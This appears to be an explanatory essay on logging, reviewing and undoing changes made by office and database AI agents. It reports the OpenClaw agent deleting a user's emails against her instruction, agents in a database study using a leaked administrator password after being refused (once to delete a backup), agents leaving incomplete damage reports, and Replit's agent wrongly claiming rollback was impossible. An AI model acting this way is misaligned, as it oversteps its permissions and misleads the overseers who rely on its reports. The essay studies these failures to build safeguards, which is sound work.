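| Edit | What the sheet shows | What the list should show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent replaces a total's formula with its current result | 2,400 before and after | "Total is now a fixed number and will no longer update" |
| The agent stores an amount as text | 180 before and after | "Room cost is now text, so totals may leave it out" |
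| The agent hides a sheet | One tab fewer | "Sheet 'Suppliers' hidden, contents unchanged" |

The second edit is the same kind of error as the "False" stored as text in OfficePrism. Writing "180 → 180" in the list would confuse the user, so the program has to describe the difference in words.

### Inboxes and the OpenClaw case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent condensed its history, and Yue says it lost the instruction when it did so. The agent began clearing the inbox, and she couldn't stop it from her phone.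 She had to run to the computer hosting it and end its processes.

Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds. TechRadar describes hundreds of emails deleted and archived, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete emails. Whether an email was deleted or archived matters to the inbox's owner because she can still search for an archived email, while a deleted one usually disappears from the bin after a limited time.

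After a run like this, with invented numbers and a few more kinds of change, the list might look as follows:

| Order | Group | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules | New rule: forward every invoice to an address outside your company |
| 2 | Sent | 4 messages, 2 of them to people outside your company |
| 3 | Deleted | 214 messages, 31 of them unread; in the bin until 25 March |
| 4 | Archived | 96 messages, still searchable |
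| 5 | Drafted | 3 messages that nobody has received |

The forwarding rule comes first because it keeps sending out new emails after the agent has stopped. A draft has had no effect on anyone, so it can come last. The program should group the deleted messages by sender and show separately any that are unread or from someone the user often writes to.

The list should also show the manifest's "requested" field. Seeing Yue's request for suggestions next to the deletions would have made the violation obvious. The program must take that request from the saved original, since the agent's history no longer contained it. If the agent stopped partway through a batch, the list should identify the messages whose status is unknown.

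When Yue later confronted the agent in the chat, it admitted breaking her rule, according to the exchange quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Windows Central reports that the agent also claimed to have saved the rule in its memory. Like Mira's promise in *Agents of Chaos*, this claim is unverified until a program finds the rule in the memory file.

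A list at the end of the task would have come too late to save Yue the run to her computer. She would have needed a running count of deletions on her phone and a stop button that worked regardless of what the agent did.

### Business records

The retailer's database might record the wrongly closed customer account as "cust_4471.status_cd: A → C". The user knows the same field as "Account" and its values as "active" and "closed". A program can take these names from the form she normally fills in. That is safer than having a model translate the database codes, because a wrong translation could hide the mistake. The original entry can stay behind a link for whoever repairs the record.

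Clear names would not be enough to reveal this mistake, since "Account closed" is just what the user expects to read after asking the agent to close duplicates. She needs the two records that the agent treated as one customer:

| | Account the agent closed | Account the agent kept |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Eva Larsen | Karin Larsen |
| Address | 14 Mill Lane | 41 Mill Lane |
| Last order | Floor lamp, paid, due tomorrow | Light bulbs, delivered in May |

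The different first names and house numbers show that these are two people. The linked order shows what will go wrong if nobody corrects the mistake today. If the other thirteen closures have matching names and addresses and no open orders, they can share one line so that the doubtful one stands out.

### What office products show

Office agents already do some of this, mostly for changes inside a single file. While Copilot edits a workbook, Excel highlights the changed cells and gives the changed sheets a green tab. These markings clear once the user is done, according to Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026), so someone who comes back later needs a lasting record.

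Excel's Show Changes pane lists who changed what, where and when, along with the previous value. The list starts with the newest change and goes back up to 365 days, according to Microsoft's *Show changes that were made in a workbook*. Since May 2026, the web version has also marked edits that someone made with Copilot (*What is New in Excel for May 2026*, 2026).

The Show Changes pane covers values and formulas, but Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel* lists formatting, charts, PivotTables (summary tables) and hidden cells among the changes the pane leaves out. Copilot can create charts and PivotTables and apply formatting, so the pane doesn't show some of its work. For edits made through add-ins, which is how ChatGPT and Claude work in Excel, the pane may not show the previous values. A user can also clear the pane for everyone who shares the workbook, although earlier versions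 of the file remain.

A user can ask Copilot what it changed, but Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* says that it can report only what is in the workbook's change history. The page refers users to earlier versions of the whole file for restoring several changes. Going back to an earlier version is riskier in a shared workbook because it can also remove colleagues' later work. *What is New in Excel for August 2026* (2026) adds that Copilot can help undo specific edits or restore formulas. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* warns that anyone with access to the file can see Copilot's changes once the user has saved them.

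OpenAI leaves more of the work to the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* tells people to review formulas and changed cells, and to duplicate an important file first so they can go back to it. It also suggests asking for a list of exactly what changed, which the model itself writes. Recent edits in Excel are simpler to reverse. Wu (2025), in *Excel announces undo support for 3rd-party web add-ins*, reports that the normal Undo button now reverses most actions by such add-ins.

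Anthropic's Word add-in comes closest to a view in which the user decides on each change. If she turns on its tracked-changes mode, every edit appears as a revision that she can accept or reject. The add-in's activity doesn't appear in a company's audit logs, so the marks in the document may be the main record that colleagues can see, and accepting a revision removes its mark. Anthropic says Claude for Excel warns before it overwrites existing data. It can also record its actions in a separate "Claude Log" tab, which is again the agent's own account.

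None of these views would show all the changes from the client review, in which the agent changed five systems. The budget edit could appear in Excel's pane, but the user would have to check the agenda's sharing settings to see the client's new access.

### Whether better displays help people find mistakes

The most relevant experiments are three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

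In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and checked the results. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the twelve attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

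The second study compared three ways of presenting a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the differences may partly reflect the tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, which is a reason to show people outcomes before steps.

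For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the checklist and compared it with the original display. Every participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

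Participants made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new display. Based on the published averages, they appear to have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came from wrongly rejecting two fewer right answers. The new display made people faster and more confident but did not help them catch more mistakes. With twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

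Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside fulfilled requirements raised users' confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own record, so requirements that the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. A manifest built from independent records should have fewer such errors. But even a correct tick can mislead. The client's edit access to the agenda is a confirmed change, and a user could easily take a tick beside it to mean that the change is fine.

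These participants judged answers to questions rather than lists of changes, and they could search the web. PISTA's test is closer to office work. Its 16 participants were mostly graduate students, and the rest were financial analysts. They compared PISTA, which pauses after each important step, with an agent that edited the workbook directly and then wrote a summary. With PISTA, they found slightly more problems and explained the agent's work in more detail (4.38 relevant points on average, compared with 2.94).

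However, only 6 of the 16 used the panel that showed the formulas, and one said that trusting PISTA more made thorough checking seem less necessary. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* concludes that people should take part in the work instead of reviewing it afterwards. I don't think the comparison settles this, because the other agent offered only a summary. A good list of changes might have worked as well as the pauses, without requiring the user to stay at her desk.

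### A tidy list and the urge to approve it

People often approve changes without reading them, even when the display is clear. Participants who tested *TreeWriter* (2026), an AI writing tool, liked its highlighted edits. But many said they often accepted suggestions without close inspection, even though a dialogue box asked them to confirm. They may have had alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings after many harmless ones, or they may have trusted the edits. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which seventeen developers also described using spot checks and rules of thumb rather than fully reviewing their agents' work.

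A neat summary can also make people overestimate how well they have checked an agent's changes. *Explaining Too Much?* tested displays of a model's reasoning rather than its changes, and found that summaries raised trust without improving performance. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

Copilot's list of applied changes shows how a screen can encourage this. In Chris Menard Training's *Excel Copilot Now Works on Local Files (Edit with Copilot)*, the list includes corrected spelling, dates and number formats, and one green "Done" button accepts everything. That is convenient for formatting, but on the client review's screen the same button would approve the client's access to the agenda along with the new meeting time.

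A safer screen would ask for a decision on only the first two entries, the access and the room, and let the user close the rest without approving each one. It would also ask "Should the client be able to edit the agenda?" instead of "Approve this change?", because she can't answer the more specific question without knowing what the change is. The paper on PISTA cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces that forced people to think reduced their overreliance on AI, but people preferred less demanding systems even though they did worse with them. If the screen asked such a question about all fourteen recalculated cells, the user would soon get into the habit of clicking through the questions.

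## Using a manifest to undo mistakes

A person who wants to reverse an agent's work has three options. *Restoring an earlier state* means replacing the current data with a saved copy, such as last night's version of a budget. An *inverse action* reverses one change exactly without affecting anything else, for example by setting one cell back from 180 to 120 euros. A *compensating action* offsets an effect that can't be erased, for example by sending a correction after a wrong notice. Restoring requires only a saved copy, but inverse and compensating actions require a list of what changed.

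### Classes of reversibility

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. "Idempotent" actions, as the paper uses the word, change nothing outside the agent. "Reversible" actions have an exact inverse, "compensable" actions can only be offset, and "irreversible" actions have no compensation or one whose cost is prohibitive.

Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). Their extra class, R3, covers changes that need another person, an outside process or open-ended effort to repair, and it includes all changes to access. The client review's changes would fall into these classes:

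| Change | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the attendees' calendars | Idempotent | R0, no effect |
| Budget cell and contact date | Reversible | R1, restorable, if the software saved the old value |
| Meeting moved | Reversible | R1, leaving the notices aside |
| Room, until Thursday 18:00 | Compensable | R2, compensable |
| Room, after 18:00 | Irreversible | R3, since a refund depends on the venue |
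| Client's access to the agenda | Reversible, apart from what the client has read | R3 for the access, R4 for anything disclosed |
| Notices to the three outside guests | Compensable | R4, if they count as a disclosure |

The classes differ most on the notices. Zhai and colleagues give sending a correction after an email as an example of compensation, while Waghmare and Sufi treat delivering content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The user would send the same correction either way. The choice of class matters more before the notices are sent, because Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy never lets an agent take an R4 action on its own.

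Waghmare and Sufi count a change as exactly restorable only if the earlier state was fully recorded, the user already has the right to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The moved meeting fails the last test, since three guests outside the company have probably read about it. It still counts as R1 because, under a separate rule, a change that sends incidental notices is classified by whether the change itself can be restored. A stricter reader could reasonably call it R4.

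Such judgements vary a good deal. Sufi rated 148 tools with help from an AI model. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft list, 67 were higher and six were lower. A manifest builder also can't take the class from the labels that developers attach to tools under the Model Context Protocol, because those labels can't express compensation.

A class can also expire, as the room's does at 18:00. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, handle this with an inverse that counts only while a condition holds:

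score = *w* × [condition holds]

The bracket is 1 or 0, and *w* is the rule writer's confidence, up to 1. A plan with several undo steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one permanent step reduces the whole plan's score to zero. POLAR uses the score to block an agent's call before it runs. Blocking calls this way raised the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type, and in one of six for the retail tasks. Refusing whatever can't be undone stops a lot of useful work, which is a reason to allow more actions and record how to reverse them.

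### Undoing the client review

Suppose the client phones at 11:00 on Thursday to say that she can't come on Friday after all. The user wants the review back at 14:00 that day, and everything else as it was. She could proceed as follows:

1. **Remove the client's access to the agenda.** No other entry depends on it, and the client can keep editing until it is gone. The agenda's version history will show whether she already has.
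2. **Check that Thursday at 14:00 still works.** The attendees have had an hour to fill the gap in their calendars. If it no longer works, the user has lost nothing by looking.
3. **Move the meeting back.** The calendar will probably send new notices, so the explanation belongs in this update. A separate correction would give twelve people two messages to reconcile.
4. **Cancel the room before 18:00** and wait for the venue to confirm.
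5. **Correct the budget**, once she knows that the company won't have to pay for the large room.
6. **Set the next-contact date back to Thursday.**

This differs from reversing the log. The agent booked the room before it edited the budget, so a program working backwards would restore the old figure first. If the venue then refused the cancellation, the budget would be wrong again. The budget figure describes the room's cost, so the program should change it only after learning whether the room was cancelled.

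Changes must be undone in reverse order when a later change depends on an earlier one. If an agent creates a folder and then moves a contract into it, the program has to move the contract out before it deletes the folder. If the program has no information about how the entries are related, it should use reverse order by default, but a manifest that links each change to its cause allows a better order.

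Step 5 has a complication. At 10:40, a colleague changed the same budget cell from 180 to 195 euros. The manifest contains the value before the agent's edit and the value after it, which is enough for a simple rule:

if now = after, write the value from before; otherwise, ask a person

Here the current value is 195 and the agent's was 180, so the program should stop and prompt the user. The colleague may have added 15 euros for coffee, which would make the right figure 120 + 15 = 135, or she may have corrected the price of the large room to 195, which would make it 120. The three stored numbers are the same in both cases, so no program can determine the right figure without information about why she made the edit.

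Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens without such a rule. They had a program edit four text files, and sometimes a simulated colleague made a later edit. They then tried three ways of undoing the program's edit.

| Later edit by someone else | Put the old file back | Undo only if unchanged | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
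| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

All four files gave the same result in each case. The approach also worked in a small database, where the reversal first checked the row's current value. It restored the row when only other rows had changed, and did nothing when somebody had edited the same row.

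Careless undoing can remove someone else's work. In one Git test, "undo the last commit" removed a colleague's later commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. In another test, the agent had created a table and someone else had added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact earlier state but destroyed the row, and a comparison with the copy from before the task would not have detected the loss.

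These were small, deliberately chosen cases in which each edit finished before the next began. They don't show what would happen if a colleague were typing while the program checked the cell.

The undo buttons on the screen also have to change with time. After 14:00, "Move back" no longer makes sense, and after 18:00 "Cancel" should read "Cancel without a refund". A guest who reads the correction learns that the meeting is on Thursday again, but she doesn't get back the train ticket she cancelled at 10:30. Each reversal is also a new side effect, so it needs its own entry in the manifest.

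### Sagas and compensation in reverse

The agent in the client review finished its task, but much of the research on automatic undoing deals with tasks that fail partway. That research draws on "sagas", an idea that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published in 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a saga as a long job that a program splits into small transactions, each of which takes effect straight away and has a compensating action prepared for it.

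Suppose a traveller needs a flight, a hotel and a car. The program books the flight (*T*₁) and the hotel (*T*₂), but no car is available. It then runs the compensations in reverse:

*T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁

*C*₂ cancels the hotel and *C*₁ cancels the flight. Unlike one large transaction, this approach doesn't hold up the airline's database while the program looks for a car. But the flight booking existed for a while, so the airline may charge a fee for cancelling it.

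An agent chooses its steps as it goes, while a programmer who writes a saga knows them in advance, so RAC takes the steps from a log of the agent's tool calls. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then uses a model to find another tool. If neither works, it goes back through the log from the last completed call to the first. To undo each call, it looks up a paired tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and gets the details that tool needs, such as the booking reference, from the original call's reply. The pairs come from the developer's settings, the tool's description or, if neither provides one, a model.

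On the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, agents with RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks, compared with 82%, 90% and 45% for ordinary agents. Handing the customer to a human also counted as success if the agent left no unwanted changes. SagaLLM, which plans a whole saga before starting, did about as well as RAC.

Perera and colleagues then wrote three harder tasks whose instructions didn't mention the possible failures, and ran each three times:

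| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine fails temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine fails permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task, in which the agent has to cancel two completed bookings, is the closest to what a manifest is for. It was also RAC's weakest result. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with the stronger GPT-5.4, every method failed the task in all three runs. Three runs are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code before testing it. Still, automatic compensation can go badly wrong. In an extra test without the usual limits, SagaLLM kept replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it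 stopped.

RAC would not have helped in the client review, because every call succeeded and nothing would have triggered it. Two of its design choices would also be wrong for a manifest. First, RAC treats a call as having no side effect if it finds no compensating tool. This is convenient for a tool that prints a line of text, but it would treat the twelve notices as if they were never sent. Second, RAC reverses everything, so a user who objected only to the client's access would also lose the new meeting time.

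Zhai and colleagues propose a more selective rule for users who change their minds while the agent is working. The agent goes back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, and plans again from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting over, which discarded 14.6 times as many finished steps. If the user decided the old room was big enough, the agent would keep the new meeting time and cancel the new room. But it would also discard everything it did after the booking, including edits she might want to keep. With a manifest of the finished task, she can choose which individual entries to undo.

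### Rewinding the agent's memory

Many programs let a user return an agent to an earlier point in its conversation and continue from there. This shortens the history the model reads and always works because the history is only text, but it has no effect on the calendar or the room booking.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and restores the files in the agent's working folder together with its history. The agent also receives a summary of the abandoned attempt so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. Zhuang and colleagues state that the system can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, which include nearly everything the office agent did.

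An agent that no longer has any record of an action may take it again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers 500 dollars to Bob and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a point before the transfer, and the agent sends the money again. The bank would reject a duplicate with the same reference number, but the model generates a new one, so Bob receives 1,000 dollars. In tests with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. An idempotency key would prevent this only if the software itself kept the original key outside the agent's history and attached it to the repeated request.

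Rewinding an agent can also restore permissions it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data with a single-use code. The agent uses the code, and an employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent has the code again and can use it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts to reuse a code this way succeeded when the simulated service checked only that the code was genuine, but the service rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used codes.

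Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover side effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. They propose a log of irreversible actions that is kept when the user rewinds the agent to an earlier state. After a restore, a model compares each new call with the log. If the call has the same meaning as an earlier one, the software returns the saved reply without acting. If it differs, for instance in the recipient, the software blocks it until the user explicitly starts a new branch. Nobody had built this when the paper appeared, and the model could compare calls incorrectly. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) has since turned the requirement into formal rules and checked five frameworks against them. A change manifest already contains most of what such a log needs, but it must be stored outside the history that the user rewinds.

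After an undo, someone also has to decide whether to remove the mistake from the agent's history. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* tested a version of this removal at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value, with another model then taking over.

| History given to the next model | Share of the next few values it got right |
|---|---|
| Mistake left in, with a note giving the correct value | 66% |
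| Mistake left in, with an empty note of the same length | 51% |
| Mistake left in, no note | 50% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

In all four cases, the saved data still contained the wrong value. The rewritten history did worst even though it contained the correct value, perhaps because the next model assumed the step was finished. The note and the rewritten step also differed in position and apparent author, so honesty may not explain the whole difference in results. When an undo is only partly complete, it is safer to leave the mistake in the history and add the manifest's account of what has and hasn't been reversed.

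Research on this kind of recovery is still limited. *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works on agents with lasting memory and finds that they deal more with storing and retrieving state than with repairing it.

### How much data survived in nine databases

Undoing also depends on whether the old data still exists. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* measured this in 9,468 trials, with hypotheses registered in advance. Six small models worked on a fictional shop's data in nine database systems. The tasks contained traps, such as a request to free disk space or to clean up test data that looked much like the live data. One row in fifty was marked as protected. A trial counted as a permanent loss if protected rows were missing or wrongly altered and the database's own undo functions couldn't restore them.

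The table shows the results for the four main models in the default setup, with 432 trials per system (431 for ClickHouse).

| Database | Permanent loss of protected rows | Loss that included original rows |
|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 1.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 3.2% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 4.9% |
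| MySQL | 15.3% | 7.2% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | 6.3% |

Agents behaved no better on Cassandra, where they destroyed protected rows in 62 of the 432 trials. But Cassandra saves a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, and the researchers recovered every loss from those snapshots. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for only 480 seconds, so a user who read a manifest ten minutes after the deletion would find the table gone. After seeing the first results, the researchers tested recovery on these two systems by repeating the agents' commands and attempting the repair within seconds.

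The last column matters because in 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, and the original orders survived. In 154 of those, the agent was following an instruction to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. Losing the backup is still serious for a company that relies on it.

Some figures also reflect how the researchers set up the test. MySQL normally keeps a log that can help rebuild lost data, but they loaded the data with logging switched off and cleared the log before each trial. In Valkey, they put the live data in the section where every connection starts, so 23 of its 57 losses came from commands meant to empty the test section. Loss rates also varied about as much between models, from 3.0% to 16.8%, as between databases. The table therefore doesn't show which database is safest, and small models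 may make different mistakes from the larger ones companies use.

In a separate part of the study, a script instead of agents made 22 typical mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, wherever each one applied. Without a backup, 15 to 18 of them caused permanent loss on each system, but none did with the minimum backup described in that system's documentation. The researchers made those backups just before the mistakes, with no other work in between, so the test shows that the backup procedures work but not how much of a day's work a real restore would lose.

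One of the scripted mistakes created a new administrator account. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the shop's data from the backup left that account in place, so anyone who checked only the customer and order tables would have thought the repair was complete.

### What a manifest adds to a backup

Suppose an agent deletes 40 products from the retailer's database at 10:00, and the user notices at 15:00. The last backup dates from midnight. Restoring it would bring back the products but erase the 60 orders customers have placed since then. Comparing the backup with the live database would show everything that has changed, including five products a colleague withdrew on purpose, but it wouldn't show which products she removed and which the agent did.

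The manifest makes that separation, so a program can load the backup beside the live database, copy across only the 40 products the manifest lists, and prompt for a decision on any whose number somebody has since reused. A manifest that covers accounts and permissions would also list the leftover administrator account, which restoring the tables doesn't remove. The agent's own report is a poor substitute, since agents left no usable description of the damage in at least a fifth of the database study's damaging trials.

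A manifest can't restore data it doesn't contain. The entry for a changed budget cell or contact date can hold the old value, which makes it a small backup. The entry for a deleted table with a million rows will usually hold only the table's name, the number of rows and a reference to a copy stored elsewhere. If the agent has deleted that copy too, the manifest can be used to identify what was lost, but not to restore it.

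The copy therefore has to be out of the agent's reach, and a separate folder or a rule in the instructions is not enough to ensure that. In the trials with restricted permissions, the researchers left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents came across it in 106 trials of the main set and used it in 24, usually after the database refused a command. Most used it to finish the change they had been asked to make, but in one trial an agent used it to delete the backup copy of the orders.

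For each large deletion, the manifest should record where the surviving copy is, when it was made, how long it will last and which accounts can delete it. That information has to come from the database or the hosting company, because the agent can be wrong about it. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that no rollback was possible, but the rollback worked.
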